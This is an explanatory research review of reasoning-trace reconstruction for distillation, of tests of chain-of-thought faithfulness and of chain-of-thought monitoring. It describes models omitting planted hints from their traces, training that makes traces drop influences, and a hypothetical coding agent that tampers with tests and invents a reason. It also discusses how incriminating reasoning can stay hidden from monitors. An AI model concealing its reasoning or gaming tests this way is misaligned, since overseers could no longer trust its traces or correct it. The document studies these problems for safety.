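Training on reconstructed traces easily beats training on final responses, but comparing them with the surrogate's own traces is more informative. When R1 is the surrogate, its own traces, produced without GPT-5.4 mini, bring Qwen to 43.7% on JEEBench, the same score as the reconstructions. For Llama, R1's own traces work better on both benchmarks. The reconstructions work better only for Qwen on MATH500. The style of the reconstructed traces, and much of the skill they teach, may therefore come from R1.

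R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini (87.1% and 85.1% on JEEBench), so a student had little extra to gain from the closed model. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help most when the teacher is much stronger than the surrogate. The results with R1-Distill, which scores only 32.6%, support this. Qwen reached 31.6% when trained on reconstructions and 19.7% when trained on R1-Distill's own traces.

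GPT-5.4 mini's responses evidently helped, but the benefit may not have come from its hidden reasoning. Its final responses contain worked solutions, which are probably correct far more often than R1-Distill's. A larger model also generated the reconstructions, with 7 billion parameters compared with 1.5 billion for the model that generated the other traces. And most of the 12-point difference arose because R1-Distill's own traces lowered Qwen's score. Qwen scored 28.3% before any training. Training on the reconstructions raised that by about three points, while training on R1-Distill's traces lowered it by nearly nine.

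Removing the teacher's summaries had a fairly small effect. With R1 as the surrogate, Qwen's JEEBench score fell from 43.7% to 41.6% and its MATH500 score from 76.0% to 71.8%. The summaries are the only direct evidence of what GPT-5.4 mini did before it responded, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on such evidence. Increasing the number of questions from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%, but more of R1's own traces might have helped as well.

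### Matching a teacher's habits

A reconstruction model with a single surrogate tends to write like that surrogate no matter which teacher it imitates. Shen and colleagues tried to make the trace depend more on the teacher. They collected native traces and responses from four open models (DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen) on the same programming problems. Each model also reconstructed traces for all four sets of responses without seeing the native ones. This gave 6,928 pairs, each with one native trace z⁺ and one reconstruction z⁻ for the same question and response.

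They then trained Qwen3-4B to prefer the native trace in each pair, using direct preference optimization. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β[log R(z⁺)/R₀(z⁺) − log R(z⁻)/R₀(z⁻)]),

where R is the model's probability for a trace given the question and response, R₀ is the same probability before training, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If the log-probability of the native trace rises by 5 and that of the reconstruction falls by 5, the loss drops to 0.31.

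Shen and colleagues tested whether a reconstruction resembles the reasoning of the particular teacher whose response it was made from. For each mathematics problem, they made one reconstruction from the teacher's response and another from a different model's response with the same final answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash then judged which was closer to the teacher's native trace. Counting ties as half, it chose the reconstruction made from the teacher's response 57% to 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The rate was 61% for MiMo, a model family excluded from the training data. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, the rates were 55% to 58%.

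A final response therefore carries a slight trace of how its author tends to reason or write. The judge was instructed to count phrasing and notation as well as strategy and the order of steps, so the match could be largely stylistic. Shen and colleagues state that their traces are not verbatim records of a model's internal reasoning.

The traces worked very well as training data. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base got these scores after training on DeepSeek's responses with different traces placed before them.

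| Trace | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Trace Inversion, R1 as surrogate | 28.5% | 17.0% |
| Reconstruction by a prompted DeepSeek model | 45.9% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek's native trace | 49.3% | 23.0% |
| Preference-trained reconstruction | 57.9% | 33.2% |

Across four teachers and three mathematics and science benchmarks, students trained on the preference-trained reconstructions outscored students trained on the native traces in 10 of 12 comparisons, each based on a single run. The reconstructions are therefore useful for training a capable student, but the student's accuracy is useless as a measure of how well they recover the native traces. A perfect copy would have produced the same score as the original, so a higher score means that the reconstructions differ from the native traces in some way that helps the student.

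Shen and colleagues also found that students trained on native traces usually responded more safely to harmful requests than students trained on reconstructions. For DeepSeek, the student trained on native traces responded safely 16.0% of the time, compared with 9.1% for the one trained on reconstructions. The gap was 8 to 10 points for Kimi and GLM, and there was none for MiMo. These are low rates from a very small model, but the training problems were all mathematical, so something about the native traces seems to have influenced behaviour well outside mathematics.

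The method also worked with a closed teacher, GPT-5.6 Luna. The student scored 42.8% on GSM8K after training on Luna's final responses alone and 51.8% with reconstructed traces added. The comparison did not include a student trained on an open model's own traces and responses, so it does not show how much of the gain depended on Luna.

### Details that the response cannot supply

Some systems reconstruct reasoning using only a prompt. In *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one model reconstructs traces from the final answers of Claude Sonnet 5.5, and another cleans them up. The prompt requires each trace to start with understanding the problem, then choose an approach, derive the answer and check it. The trace must also include which approaches the solver considered and why it abandoned one of them. A final response usually contains no evidence about abandoned approaches, so the model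 has to make them up.

By default, the program requires a trace to be at least as long as the teacher's response and makes the model expand any trace that falls short. It does not use the length of Claude's actual reasoning to set this minimum. In the one MATH500 problem used to check the system, the minimum was 938 tokens and the trace had 1,297. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can encourage padding.

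RECAST calls the traces "auditable", meaning well organised, self-contained and free of early statements of the answer. It distinguishes this from faithfulness, and treats each trace as a proxy that may contain post-hoc rationalization or omit what influenced the answer. The cleaning step makes these problems harder to see because it removes remarks that would reveal how the trace was produced. RECAST trained no students, so it shows that someone can produce traces in this format from a closed model's answers, but not that a student learns anything from them.

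### Traces in the student's own style

When the teacher's reasoning is unavailable, a developer can generate reasoning in the style of another model instead. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) removed the reasoning from 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max and trained a trace generator to reproduce it. Wang also trained a critic to tell genuine Qwen traces from generated ones, then trained the generator to produce traces that the critic would classify as genuine. The generator's training data included no output from Claude or GPT models. Given a response from one of those models, it writes the kind of reasoning that a Qwen model might have produced.

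GPT-6.1 Sol rated how likely each trace was to be genuine. Real Qwen traces averaged 0.66 and generated ones 0.68, or 0.82 when the critic picked the best of four. Generated traces can outscore real ones only if the judge favors traces that look typical, so this test doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

Wang then trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on five sets of 5,000 examples, all with the same coding prompts, and tested it on two programming benchmarks.

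| Source of the trace | Source of the response | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| TraceForge | Fable 5 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0% | 24.6% |
| Trace Inversion | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| TraceForge | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.2% | 60.1% |

Wang concludes that a student can learn more from generated traces in its own style than from the teacher's real ones. But Anthropic returns only summaries of Fable 5's reasoning, so the first two rows most likely compare full generated traces with summaries, which can be much poorer training data.

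The scores are also unstable. The student trained on Fable 5's displayed traces scored 66.5% on HumanEval+ at one checkpoint, 33.5% at a later one and 64.6% at the end. Wang ran each condition only once, so a final lead of 3.7 points is weak evidence. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints.

Style can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3.8-Max's real traces are also in the family style, yet the student trained on them did much worse, even though the responses in its training data also came from Qwen3.8-Max. Wang acknowledges that the comparisons don't separate style from the other differences between the methods.

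The near-total failure of Trace Inversion should be interpreted with similar caution. Wang found that its traces often restated the answer instead of deriving it, and that the student increasingly fell into repetition. But Wang's prompts were coding-agent conversations with up to 256,000 tokens of context, whereas Zhang and colleagues built the method for single questions and had already found weaker results on code. Both later papers that report poor results for Trace Inversion also propose a competing method.

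### Why answer-conditioned traces help here

All these traces come from a writer that can see the response. Lee and colleagues found that training on such answer-conditioned traces lowered a strong student's MATH500 score by 16 points, yet other work reports gains from reconstruction. The results differ partly because Lee and colleagues compared answer-conditioned traces with answer-blind ones, while the clearest successes of reconstruction are gains over training on final responses or over an untrained student. Even flawed traces can raise a weak student's score.

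Native traces are answer-blind, so comparing against them is closer to the test by Lee and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues used R1 as both surrogate and teacher, with summaries, Qwen scored 37.1% on JEEBench after training on reconstructions and 43.7% after training on native traces. Reconstructions did better by two points on MATH500, and slightly better on JEEBench for Llama. So training on reconstructions may hurt some students on harder problems, but the effect isn't consistent.

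The way the writer learned its task probably matters too. Lee and colleagues traced most of the harm to a prompt that asked for reasoning towards a given answer. The Trace Inversion model instead learns from traces that the surrogate wrote before it had an answer. If it learned perfectly, its traces would have the same distribution as those the surrogate writes, without seeing the answer, when it happens to reach the given response. The answer would therefore appear early no more often than it does in those surrogate traces.

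Preference training also teaches the model to avoid signs of hindsight, along with whatever else distinguishes the two traces in each pair, because the preferred trace is always answer-blind and the rejected one is answer-conditioned. This may be why a model with 4 billion parameters wrote better training data than much larger models that Shen and colleagues only prompted. They instructed the larger models to use the answer privately and sound as if they were solving the problem for the first time, but Peng and colleagues found that such instructions to conceal an answer did not reliably weaken its influence.

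However, learning from answer-blind traces can't be enough on its own, because Trace Inversion also learned from them and still did worse than simple prompting in most of Shen and colleagues' comparisons. A direct test would measure how early each kind of reconstruction states the answer, then train student models on versions with the line stating the answer removed.

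## Testing whether a student's written reasoning drives its answers

Students A and C could write the same explanation for 91, so reading a student's reasoning can't show whether that reasoning produced the answer. Researchers instead change the question, the trace or the network and check whether the answer changes. These tests detect different failures and often give conflicting results for the same trace.

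### Planted hints

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose at first, such as a note that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the researcher checks whether its trace acknowledges the hint. The score is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

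*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* introduced this approach in 2023, and Yanda Chen and others applied it to reasoning models in 2025. In their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the relevant cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched their answers 10,276 times in response to the five kinds that added text to the question. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

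The result depends heavily on the hint and on who judges the traces. Young also used a second method, searching for keywords and sending unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
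| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh with one method and first with the other, although Young considers the ranking of the models stable across the two. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the earlier study, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. These percentages are therefore comparable only within a single setup.

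By a rough keyword count, models also mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of their final responses. If a student were trained on such responses, its training data would therefore seldom mention what had influenced the teacher's answers.

### Cutting the trace short

Hints reveal only the influences that a researcher thought to plant. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary questions, cutting off the trace after each sentence and asking the model for its answer at that point. If that answer matches the one given after the full trace, the remaining sentences may have made no difference.

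Suppose a model writes 100 four-sentence traces for algebra problems and 100 for science questions. The table shows how often the model gives the same answer after a shortened trace as after the full one.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 30% | 35% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Science | 90% | 92% | 94% | 98% | 100% |

Lanham and colleagues summarise such results as the area over the curve, which is 0 for a model that always reaches its final answer before writing anything. Joining the algebra figures with straight lines gives a curve with an average height of (32.5 + 42.5 + 62.5 + 87.5)/4 = 56.25%, so the area over it is about 0.44. The science curve has an average height of 94.75%, so the area over it is about 0.05.

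These invented figures give the same scores as two of the real tasks, AQuA (algebra) and the harder of ARC's two sets of school science questions. The researchers used a model with 175 billion parameters. The table includes their results for four of the eight tasks and scores from a similar test that inserts a mistake into the trace.

| Task | Score, truncation | Score, inserted mistake | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
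|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% and 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% and 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% and 66% |
| ARC, easier questions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% and 96% |

The model relied a good deal on its written reasoning in LogiQA, even though its accuracy hardly improved. Accuracy gains are therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses its written reasoning.

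Truncation can make a trace look less important than it was. A model might need the first three sentences to set up a calculation and then do the last multiplication internally. Cutting the final sentence would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the model had relied on the earlier ones. Lanham and colleagues also point out that a model can settle on an answer early and still describe its reasons correctly.

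### Wrong steps, new wording and filler

One AQuA problem states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The original trace multiplies the two figures and gets 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. This change shows that the model used the trace to reach its answer.

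An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may have ignored the mistake, or it may have noticed and corrected it, which also requires reading the trace. The program that generated the mistakes produced a plausible one only about 80% of the time or somewhat more.

Lanham and colleagues ran two other tests for computation that the written reasoning doesn't describe. In the first, a model reworded the beginning of each trace without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the original model probably hadn't hidden useful information in its choice of words. In the second, they replaced whole traces with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy over answering directly. That finding may not apply to current models, since filler numbers raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-step questions by 14 points in Greenblatt's tests.

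### Whether the trace helps an observer

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. To measure this, researchers ask an observer, usually another model, to predict the answer from the question alone and then from the question and the explanation. The gain in accuracy is

accuracy(question and explanation) − accuracy(question).

An explanation that ends with "so the answer is B" makes the answer easy to predict even if everything before it is nonsense. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, therefore correct the score for explanations that give away the answer. One way is to separate the explanations that reveal the answer on their own from those that don't, calculate the gain in prediction accuracy for each group, and average the two. Suppose 80 explanations reveal the answer and give a gain of 30 points, while another 20 don't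 reveal it and give no gain. The uncorrected gain is 24 points, and the corrected gain is 15.

Even the corrected score can't show that the model used its explanation. For example, the explanation "7 times 13" would help an observer predict that Student C will call 91 "not prime", even though C only memorised the answer.

### Making the model forget a step

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of the text. They trained it to forget the information in one step of its reasoning, then asked the question again. Across four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, this frequently changed the answer. The steps that most affected the answers often weren't ones people would find plausible.

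*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes two ways to score the result. The strict score is 1 if forgetting at least one step changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. The graded score is the share of steps that change the answer when forgotten. If one step in five changes it, the strict score is 1 and the graded score is 0.2. The strict score favours long traces because each extra step is another chance to score 1.

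*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) explains that, in this test, the model answers without writing a trace both before and after it forgets the step. The test therefore checks whether the trace states facts that the network uses when it answers directly. Unlike truncation, it doesn't check whether the network uses the trace itself. A model that writes its explanation after choosing an answer can pass if the explanation states the right facts. The test also requires the model to give the same answer with and without a trace, which rules out problems that it can solve only by writing out the steps.

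### Following the information

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* divides faithfulness into three properties and proposes measures that don't need a specially designed question. Let P be the prompt, C the trace and A the answer.

- The trace is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing once the trace is known, so that the mutual information I(P; A | C) is near zero.
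- It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer.

To measure sufficiency, the researchers have a separate model predict the answer from the trace. For the other two properties, they block the answer's access to the prompt or to the trace and measure how far the answer probabilities shift. They also use gradients to compare how strongly small changes in the prompt and in the trace affect the answer.

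These measures were checked on two models that had switched their answers after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but the measure that blocks the trace put the two models in the wrong order. The results of blocking the prompt depended heavily on how certain the model was of its answer.

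This check is limited because two models can be ordered in only two ways and the standard of comparison was itself a hint test. A trace can also be highly sufficient just by stating the answer, so the paper requires all three properties together.

### Is an omitted hint unfaithful or only missing?

Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test itself. They argue that a written explanation has to compress a very large computation, so a trace that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They planted hints for three small models and found that at least 80% of the traces for switched answers did not mention the hint. They then applied other tests to those traces.

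Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B. At least half of that model's traces that could be tested by unlearning contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. Gemma-3-4B did relatively well on the dots test and poorly on the unlearning test. At least some traces that omit the hint therefore contribute to the answer or name facts that the model uses.

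The researchers also sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k switched responses would mention the hint. If n responses switched and c of them mentioned it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma's score approached 0.9 with 16 responses, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that the models were compressing their reasoning.

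This measure is very lenient. A model that mentions the hint in only 10% of its traces has about an 82% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 traces, but someone who reads a single trace will miss it nine times out of ten. More samples made little difference when the hint was an answer key in tags or a pattern of black squares, so by the researchers' own reasoning, those omissions look like real unfaithfulness.

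Their most useful finding is that a trace can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. A model might read the professor's opinion, build a case for B, and then choose B because of that case. The trace then helps produce the answer but leaves out why the model argued for B. This is a serious omission for a reader who wants to know why the model chose B, but it doesn't prove that the trace had no effect on the answer.

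### Larger models and harder problems

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models often relied less on their reasoning. On seven of their eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), Xin found that larger models relied more on their reasoning, on a task that models can't easily complete without writing.

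Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through a series of swaps. Suppose the boxes contain B, A, C, D after the first swap, and the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4. Xin changes the written state to D, A, C, B and lets the model continue. A model that relies on its trace will write D, A, B, C, while one that has tracked the boxes internally can return to the true result, B, A, D, C. The table shows results for the Qwen3 models after their full training. Random guessing would be right 4.2% of the time.

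| Model | Follows the altered step | Right without writing, 2 swaps | Right without writing, 4 or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 17.8% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| 1.7B | 85.4% | 23.3% | 5.0% |
| 4B | 91.3% | 46.3% | 4.8% |
| 8B | 94.1% | 44.7% | 5.1% |
| 14B | 99.6% | 58.3% | 3.9% |

Part of the increase occurs because a model that can't track the boxes can't follow an altered step correctly either. When Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been right before the altered step, the smallest model followed the change 43.5% of the time and the largest 99.6%. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed the same trend.

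The two sets of results are compatible. The 175-billion-parameter model could answer 96% of the easier ARC questions without reasoning, so its trace could add little. None of Xin's models could follow four swaps internally, and the larger ones were better at using what they had written. Reliance on the trace therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the model. The two-swap results suggest that this reliance will fall on short problems as models improve.

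Xin tested one artificial task, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and switched off Qwen3's separate thinking mode. The results may not carry over to the long traces of current reasoning models. A model that follows an altered step may also still be doing some parallel computation inside the network.

### Training a student to follow its explanation

A student can learn to write explanations and to answer questions as separate skills. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to connect the two. They used GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, as the teacher and T5 models with 3 billion parameters as the students.

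The teacher saw the correct answer and wrote an explanation for it. To keep the explanation relevant, the program favoured words that the answer made more likely. It gave each possible next token t a bonus of

G(t) = log P(t | question, correct answer) − log P(t | question, wrong answer),

where both probabilities also depend on the text so far. If a token has a probability of 0.3 with the correct answer and 0.1 with the wrong one, the bonus is log 3 ≈ 1.1. One question asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. Ordinary generation produced the remark that the back is not a fruit, while the new method explained that the spine supports the body. Human judges found that 63% of the new explanations supported the answer, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones. The method deliberately strengthens the answer's influence on the text, which Peng and colleagues' anchoring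 measures would count against it.

The teacher also wrote explanations for wrong answers. The student read such an explanation z′ and had to give the matching wrong answer a′, with the loss

L = −log p(a′ | question, z′).

The same question now had different answers depending on the explanation, so the student could no longer rely on the question alone. But each example had a keyword marking it as factual or counterfactual, so the student could in principle have learned to follow explanations only when the counterfactual keyword was present.

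On four sets of common-sense questions, the students' explanations became better guides to their answers, while accuracy stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues measured this by the unadjusted gain in an observer's accuracy at predicting the answers when shown the explanations. Explanations that state the conclusion, as the strawberry example does, can raise that score. Wang and colleagues also report that correcting an explanation improved these students' answers more than other students', which is better evidence that the students were using the text.

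### Students that learn from answers

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, come closest to testing answer-only students. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical and common-sense questions with answers but no reasoning. They then asked the models to reason and applied the truncation, filler and paraphrase tests to that reasoning.

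After training on CosmosQA (common sense) or MedQA (medical exams), Llama more often gave its final answer before it had finished reasoning. The filler test showed a change in the same direction, and the effect persisted when the researchers changed the size of the trained add-on. The two GPT models changed little. Llama seemed to remain more faithful after training on GSM8K, but those examples included written steps, because training on bare answers had not improved its accuracy. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the steps from that of the subject.

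One of the printed traces suggests another explanation for Llama's results. When asked about a patient with eye pain, the fine-tuned model repeated almost the same sentence step after step. Cutting such a trace short removes no information, so it shouldn't change the answer. The later steps were useless because the text had degenerated into repetition, not because the model had written a polished justification.

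Rewarding correct answers can also weaken the link between trace and answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* trained Gemma-3-1B on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. The model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. The paper also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only in testing. When the model followed a hint, its trace mentioned the hint less and less often as training went on. When only the trace positions could contribute directly to the weight updates, the model still followed hints about as often, but roughly 90% of those traces mentioned them. Its accuracy without hints was unaffected.

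None of these experiments trained a student solely on another system's answers and then tested whether the student's reasoning drove its answers. Lobo and colleagues took their answers from existing datasets, SCOTT's students saw written explanations, and the reinforcement learning experiments used known solutions. Lobo and colleagues' findings probably carry over to students trained on a teacher's bare answers, because the loss doesn't depend on who supplied the labels. A teacher's answers would differ from dataset labels mainly in their errors and biases. The case is weaker for students trained on final responses. Twist and colleagues trained on such responses but checked only whether the surviving traces were complete and their steps correct.

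### More accurate answers, less factual steps

A student's reasoning steps can also become less true while its answers improve. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's worked solutions to medical exam questions. Kimi-K2.6 then judged each step of the student's reasoning separately, instructed to ignore tone and consider only the facts. Accuracy was measured on the most common of the student's 64 answers to each question.

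| Model | Accuracy | Steps with factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 74.7% | 30.6% |
| After training on a weaker teacher | 78.8% | 41.1% |
| After training on DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.4% | 50.3% |

The teacher's own error rate was 17.3%, so the student had not simply copied bad reasoning. The increase in errors after training is more reliable than the exact rates, which depend on the judge. With another model as the judge, the share of steps with errors rose from 9.7% before training to 17.3% after. In a clinical expert's blind check of 150 steps, it rose from 27.4% to 40.7%. Discarding wrong answers doesn't solve the problem, because the error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5% when both versions of the student answered correctly.

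Accuracy could rise without the student getting every claim about symptoms and mechanisms right, because there were only a few options to choose between. Training corrected the student's majority answer on 159 questions, and on 123 of them the right option had already been its second most common choice, so a modest shift in the votes was enough. The error rate did not rise on ARC's harder science questions, where the explanations are short and closely tied to the answer. The rate fell for Mistral-7B, a weaker student with much more medicine to learn.

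A model's answer can depend on a false step, and Jiang and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They cut off each trace after successive steps and measured the probability of the option the model eventually chose. Before any reasoning, this probability averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the trained one. The trained model also settled on its answer later, after 1.69 steps on average instead of 1.35, although its traces were shorter. If anything, its answers seem to have depended more on its reasoning, even though more of that reasoning was false. It doesn't seem to have been inventing more justifications for answers it had already chosen. The researchers did not correct the false steps and rerun the model, so the test doesn't show whether those steps in particular affected the answers.

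## What this means for monitoring a model by its written reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's reasoning trace and flags signs of trouble. The developer can then block the response, replace it or send it to a person for review. OpenAI already uses such monitors on its reasoning models and internal agents, according to Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Monitoring works only if the trace contains the evidence the monitor is meant to detect, and a student that had to supply its own reasoning may have learned to write traces that omit it.

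### The argument from necessity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a trace may reveal what a model is doing. First, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though training could remove that tendency. The second, stronger reason is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through its written text.

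Written reasoning helps a monitor only if four conditions hold. The behaviour must require a chain of steps too long for the network's layers, and the model must carry that chain in its text. The monitor must understand the text, and the text must include the part that matters. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to write understandable traces because these models learned to use language from people. They concede that a trace could contain only the harmless part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays inside the network. They also note that some harmful actions need little reasoning, and that there will be more of these as models do more of their thinking internally.

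How useful a trace is for monitoring also depends on how the model learned to write it. If training rewards only the final answer, the trace can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. If a model reasons only because it was asked to, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful as everything else it writes.

### What a monitor could learn from three students

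A student that answers directly, either because it trained on bare answers or because fine-tuning made its traces disappear, leaves a monitor no trace to read. But by the argument from necessity, it can't have carried out a long chain of reasoning before a one-word answer, because that would require written steps. If it writes a long final response, it can reason there, so the monitor should read that too. Asking the student to explain its answer is less useful, because it may make up a justification afterwards.

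When a student trained on answer-conditioned traces solves a problem that it can't solve without writing out its reasoning, the text must carry some of the computation. On easy problems, the trace may play no part in producing the answer. The student also learned how a trace should look from examples written with the answer already given, so a false start or an expression of doubt may be pure imitation. A monitor can still identify which facts the student cites and, often early on, which answer it is heading for, but can learn much less about why the student preferred that answer to the alternatives.

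The argument applies best to a student that wrote its own traces and trained on the ones that led to correct answers. On hard problems, training kept those traces because they helped, so a monitor can expect to find steps that the answer depends on. But this training doesn't reward a model for writing clearly or for naming everything that influenced it. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which rewarding outcomes made models drift away from legible English. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, models mentioned hints in their traces less often as training went on.

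Another problem arises if the "correct" answers come from another system. Suppose a teacher model's hiring decisions favour applicants from one city. A student model rewarded for matching those decisions may find a respectable argument for each one in experience or qualifications that happen to correlate with the city. Its traces could faithfully describe its own reasoning and still never mention the bias that shaped them.

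### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect some property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning trace. Guan and colleagues point out that the trace must contain the relevant information and the monitor must understand it. They introduced tests of monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups of these tests. Intervention tests change the input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect the effect. Process tests use problems with known routes to the answer and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the trace. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor notices behaviour that researchers can verify from the output, such as cheating on an impossible coding task.

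Intervention tests are hard to score because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a hint raises the share of responses that choose option B from p₀ = 20% to p₁ = 80%. The hint must then have caused at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 75%

of the B answers. If the monitor flags 60% of them, its sensitivity is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, with a maximum of 1. The full score, which Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) set out in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, is

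g-mean² = sensitivity × √(N₀ × N₁).

N₀ is the share of no-hint responses that the monitor doesn't flag, and N₁ is the same share for responses that had the hint but didn't choose B. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags every response, or none, scores 0.

*CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post, explains that multiplying a monitor's success rates on misbehaviour and on everything else gives a score that doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10% of everything else scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, whether 500 or 10 of 1,000 responses are bad. Its F1 score, which combines the share of misbehaviour caught with the share of flags that are correct, is 0.84 in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

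The sensitivity figure can be too high, though. Of every 100 B answers in the example, the hint caused at least 75 and the monitor flagged 60. If all 60 flags fell among those 75, the monitor caught 80% of them. If 25 of the flags fell on answers the model would have given anyway, it caught only 35 of the 75, or 47%. Fu and colleagues proved that the true rate lies between two such bounds, and that the standard score uses the upper one. The choice of bound can reverse a conclusion, as in one of their experiments, where training raised a model's score by 12 points with the upper bound and lowered it by 6 with the lower.

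Chance is another source of error. Guan and colleagues sample 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without it, so an intervention with no real effect will often seem to have one. In one training run, monitorability on a test of deliberate underperformance appeared to fall at later stages. When they used some of the samples to choose questions and the rest to score them, too few questions showed a real effect to support any score at those stages.

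Longer traces also tend to be easier to monitor, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares models at similar output lengths. But shorter traces aren't always harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found similar monitorability in two related models, even though one wrote shorter traces.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a less resource-intensive approach, in which a language model rates each trace for legibility and coverage. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. These ratings can't establish that a student used its trace, because a good post-hoc rationalization, which is easy to read and leaves out no steps, could get the highest score on both.

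### Useful but unfaithful, faithful but useless

Suppose a monitor has to detect whether a coding agent will tamper with the tests that check its work. One agent edits tests out of habit, and its trace reads, "These tests contradict the specification, so I'll change them." The trace is unfaithful because the reason is invented, but it still shows the monitor that the agent is about to edit the tests. Another agent's trace reads, "Use the second approach from my notes." This trace is faithful because the agent does follow its notes, but a monitor that can't see the notes can't tell whether that approach involves tampering.

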